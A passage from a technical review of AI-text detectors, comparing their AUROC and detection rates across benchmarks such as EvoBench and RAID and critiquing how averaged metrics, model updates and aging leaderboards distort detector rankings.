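| Wu and colleagues | Wrote an article from the first sentence of a human one | Ebrahimi and colleagues | 0.947 |

The four rows with texts from Chen and colleagues, who developed the ImBD detector, differ only in the generator's task, so the task must account for Fast-DetectGPT's drop from 0.991 to 0.268. A rewritten article takes its content, and probably much of its wording, from a journalist, and Fast-DetectGPT usually rated it as more human than the original. The task also changed the ranking of the eight detectors, with Fast-DetectGPT third on articles the model wrote itself and last on rewritten ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that an AUROC is meaningful only if researchers report it separately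 for each task. Fast-DetectGPT's average over the four tasks, 0.692, is not close to its score on any of them except perhaps polishing.

ImBD scored much higher, with an AUROC of 0.866 on rewritten texts and 0.985 on polished ones. Its training examples were texts that GPT-3.5 had polished, so the test matched its training unusually well.

The last two rows of the table have a different explanation. Their texts come from *Who Wrote This?* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), by the group that built DetectRL. The paper introduces GECScore, a detector that uses a language model to correct a text's grammar and then measures how similar the corrected version is to the original. Human texts usually need more corrections, so a text that hardly changes is more likely to be machine-written.

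Wu and colleagues generated text much as Bao and colleagues did. They told the generator to act as a news writer and gave it the first sentence and a word count. They used a temperature of 1 rather than 0.8, which should make detection slightly harder, and human texts of at least 300 words, which should make it easier. These differences seem too small to account for the fall in Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.991 to 0.759.

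The rerun shows that the detector's set-up matters more here. Ebrahimi and colleagues almost certainly had the same texts as Wu and colleagues, because OpenAI's two RoBERTa detectors, which have no scoring model to choose, got practically identical AUROCs in both papers for all five generators. But Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on GPT-3.5's articles rose from 0.759 in Wu and colleagues' paper to 0.947 in the rerun. The difference most likely comes from the choice of models. Wu and colleagues used GPT-Neo to stand in for the generator, whereas Bao and colleagues had GPT-J propose the alternative tokens and GPT-Neo score them. Ebrahimi and colleagues reproduced Bao and colleagues' news results almost exactly on the original texts, so they probably used that pair.

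This matters for the claim that GECScore is the best detector. In Wu and colleagues' results, its main version had an average AUROC of 0.980 on news, compared with 0.845 for Fast-DetectGPT. Both averaged about 0.992 on stories, so GECScore's whole advantage came from news. In the rerun, Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.958 on the same news texts, which would reduce GECScore's lead there to about 0.02.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also could not reproduce GECScore's original result in their rerun. They tested the version that uses a small grammar-correction model, CoEdIT, and its AUROC averaged 0.454 on news, below chance. They give the original figure as 0.892, but that is the F1, and the original AUROC was 0.948. A drop this large suggests a fault in one of the two implementations more than a weakness in the method. GECScore's place in the ranking is uncertain until someone explains the drop.

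Medical answers can also change the ranking. Ebrahimi and colleagues reran Bao and colleagues' comparison on texts by GPT-4. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.905 on news and 0.961 on stories, almost the same as in the original, but 0.690 instead of 0.850 on medical answers. This lowered its average from 0.906 to 0.852 and put RADAR first, with 0.885. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the weak medical results to specialised vocabulary, but Bao and colleagues' answers came from the same dataset and must have been just as technical. The texts or their preparation probably differed, because OpenAI's RoBERTa detectors also scored differently on the two sets of medical answers but not on the news.

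### Fifteen detectors on seven test sets

Stowe and Patil measured how much rankings change when the same people run every detector. They took seven English test sets from four collections: MAGE, RAID, M4 and HC3 Plus, an extended version of HC3. Each of the fifteen detector versions had an AUROC of 0.60 or less on at least one test set, and fourteen of them reached at least 0.82 on another. The table shows five of these versions. The mean rank is a detector's average place among the fifteen, so lower is better.

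| Detector | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC | Mean AUROC | Mean rank by AUROC | Mean rank by F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT with Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Binoculars | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| DeTeCtive, trained on MAGE | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 10.0 | 3.9 |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| RADAR | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 10.3 | 8.3 |

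HC3 Plus supplied the easiest test and one of the hardest. Most detectors did very well on its answers to questions, but many scored close to chance on its other test set, which covers tasks such as translation, summarising and paraphrasing. In all these tasks the generator works from an existing text, so the result fits Ebrahimi and colleagues' finding about rewriting.

DeTeCtive is a trained detector that learns to place texts by the same writer or model close together. The version trained on MAGE ties for second by mean AUROC, but is eleventh by mean rank on AUROC and first by mean rank on F1. Mean rank ignores the size of the gaps between detectors, so a detector slightly behind many others on the easy sets can lose several places but hardly any AUROC. MAGE also supplied three of the seven test sets, so an average over the seven gives it three times the weight of RAID. Stowe and Patil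 made sure no training text appeared in the tests, but a detector trained on MAGE may still have an advantage on similar texts.

F1 depends on the threshold, and changing the threshold can reverse a detector's relative strengths in precision and recall. At a threshold of 0.5, Binoculars had an average rank of 2.6 for precision and 11.0 for recall. Stowe and Patil used 1,000 texts from each collection to reset each detector's threshold so that its false positive rate equaled the share of machine texts it missed. Binoculars then ranked first for recall on every test set, but its average rank for precision worsened to 11.7.

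To summarise these shifts, they calculated each detector's mean rank under every measure, then the variance of those means. The variance ranged from 0.77 to 15.25, or standard deviations of about one and four places. Both extremes were versions of BiScope, another trained detector, fitted to different kinds of text. The version with the most stable rank was in the middle of the table under every measure, so a stable rank does not mean a detector is good.

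The study covers only English and leaves out commercial detectors, and several of its test sets date from 2023 and 2024. The age of the test sets doesn't affect the study's main lesson, because each set tested every detector on the same generators and human texts. Stowe and Patil still consider AUROC valuable in most situations. They recommend choosing several measures that suit the intended use and explaining the choice.

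They also trained their own detectors on 10,000 texts from each collection. Training on the matching collection gave a mean AUROC 0.06 higher than the best alternative, and the highest AUROC on five of the seven sets. But on the two sets of MAGE texts from unfamiliar domains, detectors trained on other collections did better than those trained on MAGE, so a shared dataset name didn't guarantee a good match there either.

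### What an average over generators conceals

When a benchmark uses the same human texts for every generator, pooling the machine texts gives an AUROC equal to the average of the generators' AUROCs, weighted by how many texts each generator supplies. If they all supply the same number, this is the simple average. The two match because AUROC is the average, over machine texts, of the share of human texts that each one outscores. The same does not generally hold for pooling across domains, because the human scores also differ between domains.

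An AUROC averaged equally over generators applies to a user who receives equal shares of machine text from each one, and few users do. On Wu and colleagues' news texts, OpenAI's smaller RoBERTa detector had an average AUROC of 0.70. It scored 0.57 on GPT-4o, 0.62 on GPT-3.5, 0.66 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.68 on PaLM 2 and 0.97 on Llama 3. If an editor received 80% of their machine texts from GPT-4o and 5% from each of the others, the AUROC would be 0.60.

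The detector's 0.97 on Llama 3 is probably a poor measure of how well it detects Llama 3 as people use it. Wu and colleagues gave instructions to the four commercial models through their online services, but the version of Llama 3 they list is the base model, without chat training. It probably continued each article from the first sentence. The detector was trained on the output of GPT-2, which also had no chat training, so Llama 3's articles may have resembled the detector's training texts more than the chat models' articles did. Averaging the five columns mixes two kinds of test and makes a detector from 2019 look moderately useful on models from 2024.

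The best detector can also change with the generator. On news articles by Llama 3, LRR had the highest AUROC in Wu and colleagues' table, 0.996, ahead of GECScore. On GPT-4o's articles, LRR had 0.669 and GECScore 0.990. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that texts by GPT-4o and Qwen2-7B, a small open model, are consistently the hardest to detect and Llama 3's the easiest. Their own results don't always follow this pattern. Fast-DetectGPT had a lower AUROC on news rewritten by ChatGPT (0.268) than on news rewritten by GPT-4o (0.397). But they are right to warn that testing on one generator can make a detector look better than it is, and their finding on Qwen2-7B shows that a generator doesn't have to be large or commercial to be hard to detect.

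An average AUROC also depends on which generators it includes. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' table for rewritten texts, the column of means covers only the four open models and leaves out ChatGPT and GPT-4o, which have their own columns. For Fast-DetectGPT on news, the printed mean is 0.509, but the mean over all six generators is 0.450. The printed mean suggests that the detector is guessing, while the six-generator mean suggests that it is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

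Listing each detector's AUROC on its worst generator next to its mean would expose most of these problems with little extra work. On Wu and colleagues' news texts, the average log probability has a mean of 0.908 but scores only 0.789 on GPT-4o, and Fast-DetectGPT has a mean of 0.845 but scores only 0.759 on GPT-3.5. GECScore's main version scores at least 0.943 on every generator. If other researchers can reproduce that minimum, it is stronger evidence for GECScore than the average.

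## Retesting detectors each time a model is updated

A company can update a model without changing its name. OpenAI released dated versions of GPT-4o in May, August and November 2024, and an AUROC reported "on GPT-4o" often comes from only one of them. *EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on each version separately to find out how well a result holds after an update.

### Twenty-nine versions of seven families

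EvoBench covers 29 versions from seven generator families: GPT-4o, GPT-4, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet, Qwen, Llama 3 and Llama 2. The Llama 2 family includes models that other developers made from Llama 2 by training it further (fine-tuning) or removing parts of the network (pruning). The other six families contain successive releases by the same company. Claude 3 Opus has no later version in the benchmark, so Yu and colleagues group it with Claude Haiku.

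Each version wrote 150 texts in each of five domains, which makes 21,750 machine texts.

| Domain | Source of the human texts | What the generator had to do |
|---|---|---|
| News | XSum | Write about 150 words from the opening of a human article |
| Stories | WritingPrompts | Write about 150 words from the opening of a human story |
| Medical answers | PubMedQA | Answer a question in about 50 words |
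| Peer reviews | PeerRead | Write about 150 words from the opening of a human review |
| Social media | Posts from an earlier research dataset | Rewrite a whole human post in different words |

The human texts and instructions stay the same across versions, so a large change in a detector's AUROC must come from the generator. Yu and colleagues ran 14 detectors. Five were trained: OpenAI's two RoBERTa models, RADAR, ImBD and Text Fluoroscopy, which some of the same researchers had developed. The other nine were zero-shot and used GPT-J and GPT-Neo as scoring models.

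Three OpenAI models generated all their texts a second time, as a check on how much chance affects the results. Of the 42 AUROCs, 35 moved by less than 0.01, and the largest change was 0.02. The check reused the same human texts, so it captures only part of the sampling error. Near 0.8, an AUROC averaged over five domains of this size has a standard error of about 0.01.

### When the lead changes hands

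Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku in March 2024 and Claude 3.5 Haiku that October. The table shows AUROC for Fast-DetectGPT and for RADAR, which was trained against a paraphrasing model.

| Domain | Claude 3 Haiku: Fast-DetectGPT | Claude 3 Haiku: RADAR | Claude 3.5 Haiku: Fast-DetectGPT | Claude 3.5 Haiku: RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
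| Medical answers | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Social media | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Peer reviews | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC was 0.07 higher than RADAR's on the older model but 0.17 lower on the newer one, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The 0.17 gap is about ten times its standard error. Much of the reversal came from the peer reviews, where Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC halved while RADAR's rose. RADAR would still lead on Claude 3.5 Haiku without them, but Fast-DetectGPT remained the better detector for stories.

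Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC also fell from 0.86 on the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.76 on the October version. RADAR's fell from 0.78 to 0.73, so Fast-DetectGPT still ranked higher. Two Anthropic models released in the same month both became much harder for Fast-DetectGPT to detect, which suggests that the company changed how it trained them, but EvoBench can't test that.

On GPT-4o, the order changed by much smaller margins.

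| Version | Fast-DetectGPT | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, as used in ChatGPT at the time of the test | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The difference between the two detectors' AUROCs has a standard error of about 0.01 to 0.016, depending on how strongly their errors are correlated. Fast-DetectGPT's lead in May and RADAR's in November could therefore both be noise. RADAR led on all three later versions of GPT-4o, but each comparison used the same human texts, so a peculiarity in those texts that favored RADAR would have helped it every time. Fast-DetectGPT's decline on news is more certain. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in May to 0.72 in November, while RADAR's stayed at about 0.99, so RADAR was the better choice for news articles throughout.

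Other updates hardly changed the ranking. The repeated test gives AUROCs for all 14 detectors on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and the April 2024 version of GPT-4. ImBD and Text Fluoroscopy ranked highest on all three, with AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.90. Fast-DetectGPT, RADAR, DNA-GPT, the average log probability and log-rank followed in that order every time. The order changed lower down, where OpenAI's larger RoBERTa detector fell from ninth place on GPT-3.5 Turbo to twelfth on GPT-4.

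### Generators that became easier to detect

Newer versions weren't always harder to detect. Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC rose from 0.80 on Qwen1.5-7B to 0.82 on Qwen2-7B and 0.83 on Qwen2.5-7B, and RADAR's rose from 0.71 to 0.73. Most of Fast-DetectGPT's gain came from medical answers, where its AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.79.

The small Llama 3.2 models were easier to detect than the older Llama 3.1 8B. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.90 on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.93 on the 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters and 0.94 on the one with 1 billion. Size may matter more than age here, since Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.88 on Llama 3.3 70B, which is newer and much larger than the 8B model. Yu and colleagues conclude that more advanced models within a family are harder to detect, but this is only a tendency, since Fast-DetectGPT did equally well on GPT-4o mini and the larger GPT-4o from May.

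EvoBench attributes the declines to overfitting, saying that researchers tune detectors to do well on the model versions in popular benchmarks. Overfitting can't fully explain the decline of Fast-DetectGPT, because it is a zero-shot detector and was published in 2023, before any of the Claude models in EvoBench existed.

*LLMTrace* (2025), which introduces a collection of AI-written text, gives an example of how a detector's training data can produce the opposite trend. One of its detectors scored 0.109 higher in F1 for each year later a generator was released, and a second showed a smaller trend that could be chance. The older generators in the test were small open models, which were scarce in the training data, while the output of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash resembled the training texts. The paper therefore warns against concluding that newer models are easier to detect.

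### EMG: one number for each family

To summarise how a detector copes with a family's updates, Yu and colleagues propose a metric called EMG, for "Evolving Model Generalization". They choose one widely tested version as the base and calculate how much the detector's AUROC changes on each other version. Then

EMG = 100 × μ / (σ + λ)

where μ is the mean of the changes, σ is their standard deviation and λ is a constant, which they set to 1. A negative EMG means that the detector does worse on the other versions than on the base.

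The baseline is Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on the May version of GPT-4o. Relative to that baseline, the AUROC changed by −2.57 points on the August version, −6.54 on the November version, −5.81 on the ChatGPT version and +0.30 on GPT-4o mini, where a point is 0.01. The mean change is −3.66 points and the standard deviation is 2.73. The EMG formula uses fractions, so EMG = 100 × (−0.0366)/(0.0273 + 1) = −3.56.

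The spread of the changes hardly affects EMG. If all four changes had been −3.66 points, EMG would also have been −3.66. An AUROC lies between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation of its changes is nearly always tiny next to a constant of 1. In practice, EMG is the average change in AUROC points, slightly shrunk.

That shrinking also makes a detector that is getting worse look better if its losses are more erratic. With an average loss of 10 points, a detector whose losses are all equal gets an EMG of −10, while one whose losses have a standard deviation of 20 points gets −8.3. Setting λ to 0.01 would make the spread matter and change Fast-DetectGPT's EMG on GPT-4o to −98, but more erratic losses would still improve the score.

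Grouping versions differently also changes the results. Fast-DetectGPT's EMG for the Haiku family is −13.16 because the calculation averages a loss of 25.6 points on Claude 3.5 Haiku with a loss of 3.6 on Claude 3 Opus. The EMG for Claude 3.5 Haiku alone would have been about −25.6.

A poor detector can also have a high EMG. Entropy has the best average EMG of the 14 detectors, +3.87, but its AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.46 on the three generators in the repeated test. When AUROC is below 0.5, a rise towards chance is a loss of information, yet it improves the detector's EMG. Yu and colleagues recommend reading EMG together with AUROC.

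RADAR ranks second, with an average EMG of +1.13, but this ranking looks doubtful. The ranking depends on values of +11.96 for the fine-tuned models and +7.30 for the pruned ones. The same paper's AUROCs for these models would give about +0.2 and −2.5, and an overall average of about −1.6.

### Fine-tuned and pruned models

Anyone can modify an openly available model, so a detector may be given text from unannounced variants. Yu and colleagues tested five variants of Llama 2 7B Chat.

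| Generator | How it differs from Llama 2 7B Chat | Fast-DetectGPT | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Base version | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | Fine-tuned on conversations | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| WizardMath 7B | Fine-tuned on mathematics | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B | Pruned, then trained further | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B | Pruned | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B Pruned | Pruned, with no further training | 0.61 | 0.79 |

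Fine-tuning lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC by 2 to 8 points, and pruning lowered it by 17 to 34. Its AUROC was 0.39 on medical answers by the model in the last row. RADAR did better on that model than on the original, so the leading detector changed here as well.

Pruning may not explain the whole drop. The unpruned model has chat training, while the Sheared-LLaMA models come from the plain Llama 2, which doesn't. Other tests suggest that this difference alone can lower Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC. *WAVEDETECT* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on texts from the RAID benchmark, the detector's AUROC was 0.80 for the chat version of Mistral and 0.65 for the plain version. A fairer test would compare the pruned models with the plain Llama 2.

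### Scoring with a pruned model

Yu and colleagues suggest that a pruned scoring model keeps the features that related generators share, so detectors that use it work better on text from modified versions of those generators. They replaced Llama 2 7B as the scoring model with three pruned models and tested five zero-shot detectors on text from fine-tuned and pruned generators.

| Scoring model | Fast-DetectGPT, fine-tuned generators | Fast-DetectGPT, pruned generators | Five detectors' average, fine-tuned | Five detectors' average, pruned |
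|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.935 | 0.685 | 0.738 | 0.579 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B | 0.915 | 0.891 | 0.727 | 0.753 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B | 0.938 | 0.807 | 0.731 | 0.637 |
| Wanda-LLaMA | 0.934 | 0.752 | 0.734 | 0.604 |

The gains on the pruned generators are large, but the two Sheared-LLaMA scoring models also wrote some of the test texts. On those texts, the detector had nearly white-box access, which would raise its AUROC even if pruning had no special benefit. Wanda-LLaMA, pruned by a different method, wrote none of the test texts, so it gives a cleaner test. With it as the scoring model, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC rose by 0.067 on the pruned generators and did not improve on the fine-tuned ones.

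The paper reports that Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B helped every detector consistently. But entropy's AUROC on the pruned generators fell from 0.734 to 0.461 with this scoring model, and most detectors did slightly worse on the fine-tuned generators. Yu and colleagues also didn't test pruned scoring models on GPT-4o or Claude updates, which are what most detector users have to deal with.

### Training on a family's first version

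For trained detectors, they propose adding texts by the first version of each model family to the training data, in the hope that the detector will recognise later versions without retraining. They retrained Text Fluoroscopy on 200 entries from HC3, with and without these added texts. The table shows average AUROC on later versions.

| Later version | Original training data | With the first version added |
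|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | 0.837 | 0.846 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| GPT-4o, as used in ChatGPT | 0.799 | 0.806 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 0.806 | 0.855 |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 0.813 | 0.858 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 0.870 | 0.872 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 0.822 | 0.840 |

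Retraining with the extra texts raised AUROC by about 0.05 for GPT-4 but only about 0.01 for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet. Some of the gain may come from having more training texts, since Yu and colleagues didn't test adding the same number of texts from an unrelated model. The retrained detector also started from a low score. In the repeated test, the ready-made Text Fluoroscopy detector reached 0.88 on GPT-4o mini and 0.85 on the April 2024 GPT-4. Even with the extra texts, the retrained detector did worse than that on GPT-4o mini and about as well on GPT-4. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

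A detector trained on one early version of a model can keep working on later versions in some model families but fail in others. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT. The versions date from June 2023 to August 2026. A detector trained only on GPT-4's rewrites caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onwards, at a 1% false positive rate. A detector trained only on Qwen2.5's rewrites caught 86% of Qwen3.8's.

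Training on all of a company's earlier versions worked better. Such detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites by 18 of the 20 versions that had a predecessor in the study, but only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Nakajima and Mizuno used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much word frequencies differed between versions. Across all pairs of versions, the correlation between this difference and detection was −0.85, so detectors transferred poorly between models that favoured different words. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors. An operator could probably measure this difference soon after a release, as a simple warning that a detector needs retraining.

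*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* reports that detectors trained on GPT-5 essays recognised o4-mini essays, and vice versa, but detectors trained on essays from other GPT models did poorly on both. A detector trained on essays from all the GPT models recognised each model's essays very well.

Adding texts from the new model to the training data helps more reliably than adding texts from its predecessors. *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for mathematical papers, at first caught 20% of GPT-6 Astra's proofs. Its makers then added 269 passages by GPT-6 Astra and 881 by Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.5% of the training data, and the detection rate rose to 75%. For Claude Opus 5.5's proofs, the rate rose only from 43% to 59%, despite the larger number of new examples.

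A detector trained on every version of a model can still miss many rewrites from one of them. Nakajima and Mizuno trained a detector on rewrites by all 23 versions, and it flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. They also ran 23 separate detectors and flagged an abstract if any one of them did. This combination missed only 1.4% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because each detector added its own false positives.

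### WaveDetect and SPADE on EvoBench

Researchers now use EvoBench to test new detectors, such as Liu and colleagues' WaveDetect, which treats a text's token probabilities as a signal, like a sound recording. A small scoring model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, calculates the probability of each token. A wavelet transform then measures how strongly these probabilities fluctuate at each point in the text, over both short and long stretches. This produces a two-dimensional map, which an image classifier labels as human or machine. Liu and colleagues trained the system on RAID, whose generators are all older than GPT-4o. The table shows their AUROCs on held-out RAID texts and on four families of updates, averaged over versions.

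| Detector | RAID | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveDetect, trained on all of RAID | 0.979 | 0.815 | 0.801 | 0.818 | 0.739 |
| WaveDetect, trained on RAID's plain texts | 0.836 | 0.854 | 0.840 | 0.877 | 0.784 |
| Binoculars | 0.841 | 0.836 | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.801 |
| RADAR | 0.828 | 0.785 | 0.783 | 0.780 | 0.733 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.767 | 0.756 | 0.762 | 0.801 | 0.737 |

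The variant trained on all of RAID, including texts altered to evade detection, won easily on RAID but trailed Binoculars on all four newer families. The variant trained only on the plain texts was slightly behind Binoculars on RAID but ahead of it on three of the four newer families. Liu and colleagues suggest that the altered texts blur the line between human and machine writing. Anyone choosing between the two variants from the RAID results alone would have picked the wrong one for newer models.

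They also report that the plain-text variant had the steadiest results on GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet. This is true of the two OpenAI families, but four other detectors varied less between versions of Claude Sonnet. The variant's lead over Binoculars on the OpenAI families is under 0.02, which is small for a test of this size.

SPADE, which compares how well a machine prompt and a human prompt predict a text, did much better. Jiang and colleagues keep the scoring model fixed and train only the two prompts, each a list of 64 vectors that takes the place of ordinary words at the start of the input. The score is

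score = log p(text | machine prompt) − log p(text | human prompt)

Training makes each prompt's own kind of text probable under that prompt, and more probable than the other kind by a fixed margin. Without the margin, training could make all text more probable under both prompts.

Jiang and colleagues trained SPADE on MIRAGE and tested it on EvoBench, leaving out the news texts because MIRAGE also contains XSum articles. They reran the other detectors with three scoring models. The table gives average AUROC.

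| Detector | Qwen3-8B (2025) | Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | Falcon-7B (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE | 0.977 | 0.974 | 0.941 |
| ImBD | 0.929 | 0.886 | 0.869 |
| Average log probability | 0.820 | 0.754 | 0.720 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.736 | 0.864 | 0.821 |
| Binoculars | 0.732 | 0.860 | 0.823 |

SPADE ranked first with every scoring model. With Qwen3-8B, it caught 92.9% of machine texts at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 68.7% for ImBD. The ranking of the other detectors depended on the scoring model. Average log probability scored 0.08 higher than Fast-DetectGPT with Qwen3-8B but 0.11 lower with Llama 3.1 8B. Binoculars did much better with Falcon-7B, an older model, than with Qwen3-8B on the same texts, so the difficulty of the texts alone does not explain its poor result with Qwen3-8B. Using a newer scoring model therefore does not reliably improve detection of text from newer generators.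 Jiang and colleagues suspect that training Qwen3-8B to reason and follow instructions changed the probabilities that these methods rely on.

SPADE was trained on MIRAGE, which includes texts by GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Llama models, so its training data covered the same families as most of EvoBench's generators. To test how much this mattered, Jiang and colleagues trained it on one family at a time, with only 500 pairs of texts. Its AUROC on EvoBench was between 0.946 and 0.970 for training families that also appear in EvoBench, and between 0.936 and 0.965 for four that don't. This is good evidence that SPADE can detect text from companies whose models it wasn't trained on.

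This result is weaker evidence that SPADE will work on future models. MIRAGE is a 2025 collection, so its generators may well be as new as EvoBench's or newer. Jiang and colleagues also average over each family, which hides the differences between versions that EvoBench was designed to show. SPADE is also known to do worse on text from models without chat training. On RAID, its average AUROC was 0.944 for the chat versions of three models and 0.776 for the plain versions.

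EvoBench's newest generators date from around the end of 2024. Yu and colleagues hoped to keep adding versions, but the 2026 tests of WaveDetect and SPADE still relied on models from that period. One of the GPT-4o entries can't be extended because OpenAI's "latest" label pointed to whichever version ChatGPT was using at the time. The benchmark also predates GPT-5, so it can't be used to test whether a detector would still work after a change as large as the one that made Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors fail.

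## How public leaderboards go out of date

A leaderboard is a public ranking that stays open after its first results appear, so anyone can submit a new detector and receive a score. New detectors are usually scored on the same texts as the first ones, and fewer and fewer people use the language models that wrote those texts. The ranking still looks current because new entries keep appearing.

### RAID and its ranking

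The best-known leaderboard for AI-text detectors belongs to the RAID (Robust AI Detection) benchmark. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built it from 14,971 human texts in eight domains: news, Wikipedia, scientific abstracts, recipes, Reddit posts, poems, book summaries and film reviews. They gave each text's title to eleven generators with a short request, such as to write the abstract of a paper with that title, and set no length.

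Dugan and colleagues also varied the decoding strategy, the rule for picking each token. Each generator produced one version of a text by always taking the most likely token and another by sampling from the model's unadjusted probabilities. The six open generators did both again with a repetition penalty, which makes a token less likely once it has appeared, so they produced four versions of each text. The five generators available only through companies' online services didn't offer this penalty and produced two. The result was 509,014 machine texts. They then altered every text in eleven ways, for example by misspelling or paraphrasing, bringing the total to more than 6 million machine texts.

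Anyone can download nine tenths of the *RAID* collection with its labels. The remaining tenth, the test set, comes without labels. According to Dugan's project page, a developer enters the leaderboard by running a detector on the test set and uploading its scores. A program compares the scores with the hidden labels and calculates the results, and a maintainer then adds the detector to the ranking.

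In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) score each detector by its true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate. In each domain, the program starts with the threshold at the average score of the human texts and moves it in shrinking steps until 5% of them lie above it. The true positive rate is the share of machine texts above that threshold. The researchers avoided AUROC because RAID has about 40 machine texts for every human one. This is a weak reason, since AUROC doesn't depend on class balance, but the choice suits users who can't accept many false accusations.

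The test set has only 200 human texts per domain, so each threshold for a 5% false positive rate depends on ten of them. The leaderboard also lists results at a 1% false positive rate, where each threshold would depend on two. Setting a separate threshold for each domain also hides a weakness that would matter to a service using one threshold for all domains.

### Eleven generators, none newer than 2023

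RAID's generators range from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, released in 2023. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues expected the dataset to go out of date and planned to release updated versions periodically. The project has since added computer code and texts in Czech and German, but its page still lists the same eleven generators.

The leaderboard's test set had apparently gained no new generators at least two years after its newest one came out. After the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the detection company GPTZero wrote in a blog post that the test set had 672,000 texts. The original test set is exactly that size, with 1,600 human and 54,400 machine texts, each in twelve versions including the unaltered one.

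An old list of generators leaves out new models, and the old ones still count towards every detector's total. RAID's published total counts every text equally, and the six open generators supply 71% of its machine texts. Five of the eleven generators are plain models without chat training, which few people use for writing today. The table shows some of the 2024 results for unaltered texts at a 5% false positive rate, split into plain and chat models. The last two columns are simple averages over the generators in each group.

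| Detector | Published total | Five plain models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai (commercial) | 85.0% | 81.1% | 90.9% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 73.6% | 71.1% | 81.3% |
| Winston (commercial) | 71.0% | 52.0% | 92.7% |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 63.4% | 79.0% |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 66.5% | 41.3% | 91.9% |

Originality.ai scored 18.5 points higher than GPTZero overall, but its whole lead came from the plain models. On the chat models, GPTZero was one point ahead, and four detectors were within two points of one another. A teacher who chose Originality.ai in 2024 because it ranked first would have been relying largely on its ability to recognise text from GPT-2 and similar models. The chat models in the last column date from 2023 or earlier, so that column doesn't show which detector is best now either.

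### When the best entries all reach 99%

In late 2024, Dugan, Zhu and colleagues ran a competition on RAID. Nine teams submitted 23 detectors over three months. The organisers wanted to know whether one detector could learn to recognise text from many generators and domains at once, so they told the teams in advance which ones the test would include. Every generator and domain in the test also appeared in the training data, and only the texts were new.

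Five entries caught more than 99% of the unaltered machine texts at a 5% false positive rate. Four were versions of a small RoBERTa model trained by the Leidos team, and the fifth came from Pangram. Binoculars, which the organisers ran for comparison, caught 79.0%. When the test included altered texts, Leidos and Pangram tied at 97.7%.

The organisers list several reasons for caution, including formatting clues such as the numbered steps in RAID's machine-written recipes. After they removed the most obvious clues, the score of a RoBERTa detector trained on RAID dropped from 92.7 to 89.7, so formatting probably explains only part of the high scores. The competition is therefore good evidence that a detector can learn a long but known list of generators, though the organisers add that it doesn't show how detectors would do on models they haven't seen.

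Scores this high also make a benchmark useless for ranking the top detectors. First and fifth place were 0.3 points apart. With 200 human texts per domain, a threshold meant to give a 5% false positive rate could easily have a true rate between 2% and 8%, so a 0.3-point gap means very little. A new detector could be much better than the current leaders and score barely higher.

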